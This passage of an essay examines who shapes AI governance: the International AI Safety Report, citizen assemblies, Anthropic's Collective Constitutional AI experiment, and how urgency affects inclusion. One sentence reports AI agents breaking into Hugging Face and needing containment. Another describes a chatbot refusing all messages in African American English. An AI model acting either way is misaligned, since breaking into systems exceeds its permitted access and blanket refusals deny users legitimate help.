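The writers had full discretion over the text, so the most international group could comment on it but not decide its content. Governments had also chosen that group's members, so Kenya's nominee was not an obvious person to repeat the Nubian Rights Forum's complaints.

It is hard to tell whether the membership affected the content. The 2025 edition has a section on bias and others on jobs, privacy, the environment and the gap in AI research between countries. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* therefore unfairly cites it as an example of safety reports that largely neglect bias and fairness. Alondra Nelson, who had criticised narrowly technical safety work in *Science*, was a senior adviser and may have helped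 to broaden the report. Governments still nominated a broad advisory panel for the 2026 edition, but it concentrated on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and dropped the separate sections on bias and the research gap. The decision about scope seems to have mattered more than the range of nationalities.

The UN panel's preliminary report is broader, but that could reflect the broad remit governments gave the panel rather than its varied membership. The review process would provide better evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes the comments on its drafts together with the authors' responses. If the AI bodies did the same, anyone could count how often comments from reviewers in Kigali led to changes in the text and compare that with comments from reviewers in California.

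### Asking the public

Cremer and Kemp want to involve the public as well as a wider choice of experts. Following Landemore, they describe democracy as a system in which a varied public has equal power, deliberates, and then combines its preferences, for instance by voting. They suggest surveys and assemblies in which citizens from around the world discuss the futures they want. Researchers would also submit proposals for reducing catastrophic risk to deliberative assemblies and wait for ordinary citizens to approve them, because those citizens would bear the consequences.

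Part of their argument is that voters would act as a safeguard, because ordinary people would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the odds of a space-faring future. They cite surveys in which the public opposed using nuclear weapons and supported strong action on climate change. But they also cite public opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and many experts think that opposition is excessive. If a town rejects a nuclear power station and burns coal instead, its caution about one danger increases another. An assembly on AI could make the same mistake, for example by banning an experiment that would have revealed a flaw in a system already in use.

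Cremer and Kemp don't explain who would convene a global assembly or what would happen if a government ignored it. The second problem arose in France, which convened 150 randomly chosen citizens in 2019 to propose climate policies. President Emmanuel Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. The citizens produced 149 proposals, including a law against ecocide. Macron rejected three immediately, and his government weakened others. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. They had plenty of time, information and public attention, but they couldn't make the government keep its promise.

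An experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, went further in one respect, by using public opinion to train a model. Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues described it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, sex, income and region, used the online platform Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

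Polis sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike, estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement, and multiplies those shares to score each statement. Suppose one group has 80 per cent of the participants and the other has 20 per cent. A statement that 95 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller one support has 80 per cent support overall, but its score is 0.95 × 0.20, or 0.19. A statement with 70 per cent support in both groups is less popular overall but scores 0.49. A large group therefore can't get its way just by outvoting a small one.

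The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, or list of principles, for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic's staff had written, but the public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. They trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On a test of social bias, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories, including race, disability and age.

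This is encouraging evidence that public input need not make a model less useful, but the public's influence was small. Anthropic's staff removed unsuitable statements, rewrote others as principles, and set the level of agreement a statement needed. The company had not promised to use any principles from this research, and it took one, about disability rights, for the constitution of Claude 3, the family of models it released in 2024.

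The method also leaves out the most disputed questions. The participants split over whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, so neither view entered the constitution. Many demands for redress after colonialism would probably fail in the same way, since a sizeable group would reject them. Polis protects groups of people who vote alike, but gives no special protection to people who share a history or an ethnicity. Everyone in the experiment was American, and nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build more powerful systems, which is much closer to the kind of decision Cremer and Kemp want citizens to make.

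### Research across the two camps

One of Roytburg and Miller's three proposals for bringing safety and ethics researchers together is a shared benchmark, on which a model must both resist jailbreaks and treat different groups fairly. Each requirement can catch failures that the other misses. For example, a chatbot that refused every message in African American English would be hard to jailbreak in that dialect and could do well on a safety test, but it would fail the fairness test. For this to work, a model would have to pass each part separately, because an average score could hide a failure.

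They also suggest that conferences hold joint sessions for papers co-written by technical and social scientists, with reviewers from both fields. Reviewing would give outsiders more power than an invitation to speak, since reviewers decide what a conference publishes. Finally, they suggest combining methods. Researchers who audit systems for discrimination could use interpretability tools to look for its causes inside a model. Safety researchers could use participatory design, in which the people who will use a system help plan it, to find out what its supervisors should look for.

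Little of this exists yet. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI set up a conference for both the safety and ethics camps, but Roytburg and Miller point out that even its call for papers tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks. Silva and her co-author Serena Oduro found that papers on racial harm seldom use the vocabulary of safety. Donors can reinforce the division, because funding the two subjects separately gives researchers one more reason to keep them apart. BASE has both safety and ethics in its name, yet in its launch appeal it promised donors that it would raise money for ethics programmes separately, so that their gifts could go to work on existential risk.

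The people who already work across the divide would be hard to replace. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from their network, the share of links between authors in the same camp rose from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent. If conferences require mixed teams before more people work across the divide, the same few will get most of the requests. Other teams may add a historian's name to a finished paper to satisfy the rule.

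### Token seats, captured seats and late invitations

That historian would be a token, someone whose presence makes a project look inclusive but who can't change it. *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, by the Paraguayan digital rights organisation TEDIC, describes something similar at international summits. It presents the conclusions of a series of meetings with more than 500 participants, who judged that Northern companies and governments had captured the AI summits from Bletchley to Paris, and that civil society groups from the Global South had a largely symbolic role. Most participants advocated greater inclusion, so this is closer to a complaint than a measurement. But it fits the International AI Safety Report, whose most international group had the least control over the text.

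Elite capture is harder to see, because participants may have real influence but use it to pursue the interests of an elite. Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao reviewed hundreds of studies of local participation for the World Bank in 2013. They found that people who took part tended to be richer, better educated and better connected than those who didn't, and were more often male. AI safety fellowships probably select people in the same way, especially where the pay is poor.

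Capture doesn't always do much damage, though. Vivi Alatas and colleagues studied welfare programmes in Indonesia and found that local officials and their relatives were more likely than similar households to receive some benefits. Yet eliminating this favouritism would have increased the programmes' overall value by less than 1 per cent. Influence over a research agenda can't be counted as easily as welfare payments, so capture in AI governance could be both larger and harder to detect. Choosing some participants by lottery, as France did, would reduce capture. But a lottery can't supply a specialist in Hausa or the history of indirect rule, so it works better for assemblies than for research teams.

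Png also objects that global AI initiatives often ask civil society groups to contribute for free. A company lawyer who comments on a draft standard is on salary, while a three-person organisation in Kampala has to take the time from its own projects. The company may then use the organisation's local knowledge to sell a better product. Paying everyone at the same rate would be fairer and attract a wider range of people. But it could make them more reluctant to criticise whoever pays them, a problem the field already has with its large donors. A fund that several donors support but none controls would reduce that pressure.

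The timing of an invitation can matter as much as the payment. CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for stronger Global South participation in AI governance discussions* (2026) reports that the digital rights organisation Paradigm Initiative asked in March 2026 for greater Global South participation in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. By then, the General Assembly had already excluded military AI from both the Dialogue and the scientific panel. Companies likewise tend to decide to build a chatbot before they consult people about how it should behave. Late consultation can still catch mistakes, such as a filter that blocks harmless slang, but the people consulted can no longer choose a different project.

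### Too slow for AI?

The strongest practical objection to broad inclusion is that it takes time. Governments agreed to create the UN panel in September 2024, and its preliminary report appeared 22 months later, in July 2026. Companies released several generations of models in between. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, someone had to contain them immediately, and a citizens' assembly could not have met in time to help. People who expect dangerous systems within a few years may conclude that the existing specialists should proceed now and that others can join later.

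Cremer and Kemp distrust this reasoning because governments have often invoked urgency to avoid democratic checks. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, after accounting for the severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and governments that rely on emergency powers may be worse at disaster relief for other reasons. Still, the finding casts doubt on the assumption that concentrating power saves lives.

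Excluding countries can also make rules less effective. Encode Justice (2025), a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, warns of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move an activity to wherever the rules are weakest. If a few rich countries ban a dangerous kind of training, a company could look for a data centre elsewhere. A government that helped write the ban would have more reason to enforce it.

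The other reply is that people who join later may find the important choices already made. Png makes this point about trade and technology, where early entrants gain advantages that accumulate. The same happened at the UN, whose founders gave five countries permanent seats on the Security Council in 1945, when most of Africa was under colonial rule. Any change to those seats needs the consent of all five, and Africa, which now has 54 member states, still has no permanent seat. Png also warns against treating countries in the Global South as powerless at the UN, because they influenced many of its norms, especially after decolonisation, though they did not gain a veto.

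Delay is therefore most worthwhile for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as who sits on a permanent body, what it may study and who can change its rules. By contrast, engineers can patch a filter this week and revise the patch next month after hearing from people in Nairobi. Some urgent decisions also allow consultation in advance. An assembly could agree on the conditions under which a company must shut a system down, and leave the engineers to apply them. Emergency measures could expire after 90 days unless the assembly renewed them. But an assembly can't foresee every kind of failure, and the engineers would still have to decide whether an unfamiliar one met its conditions.
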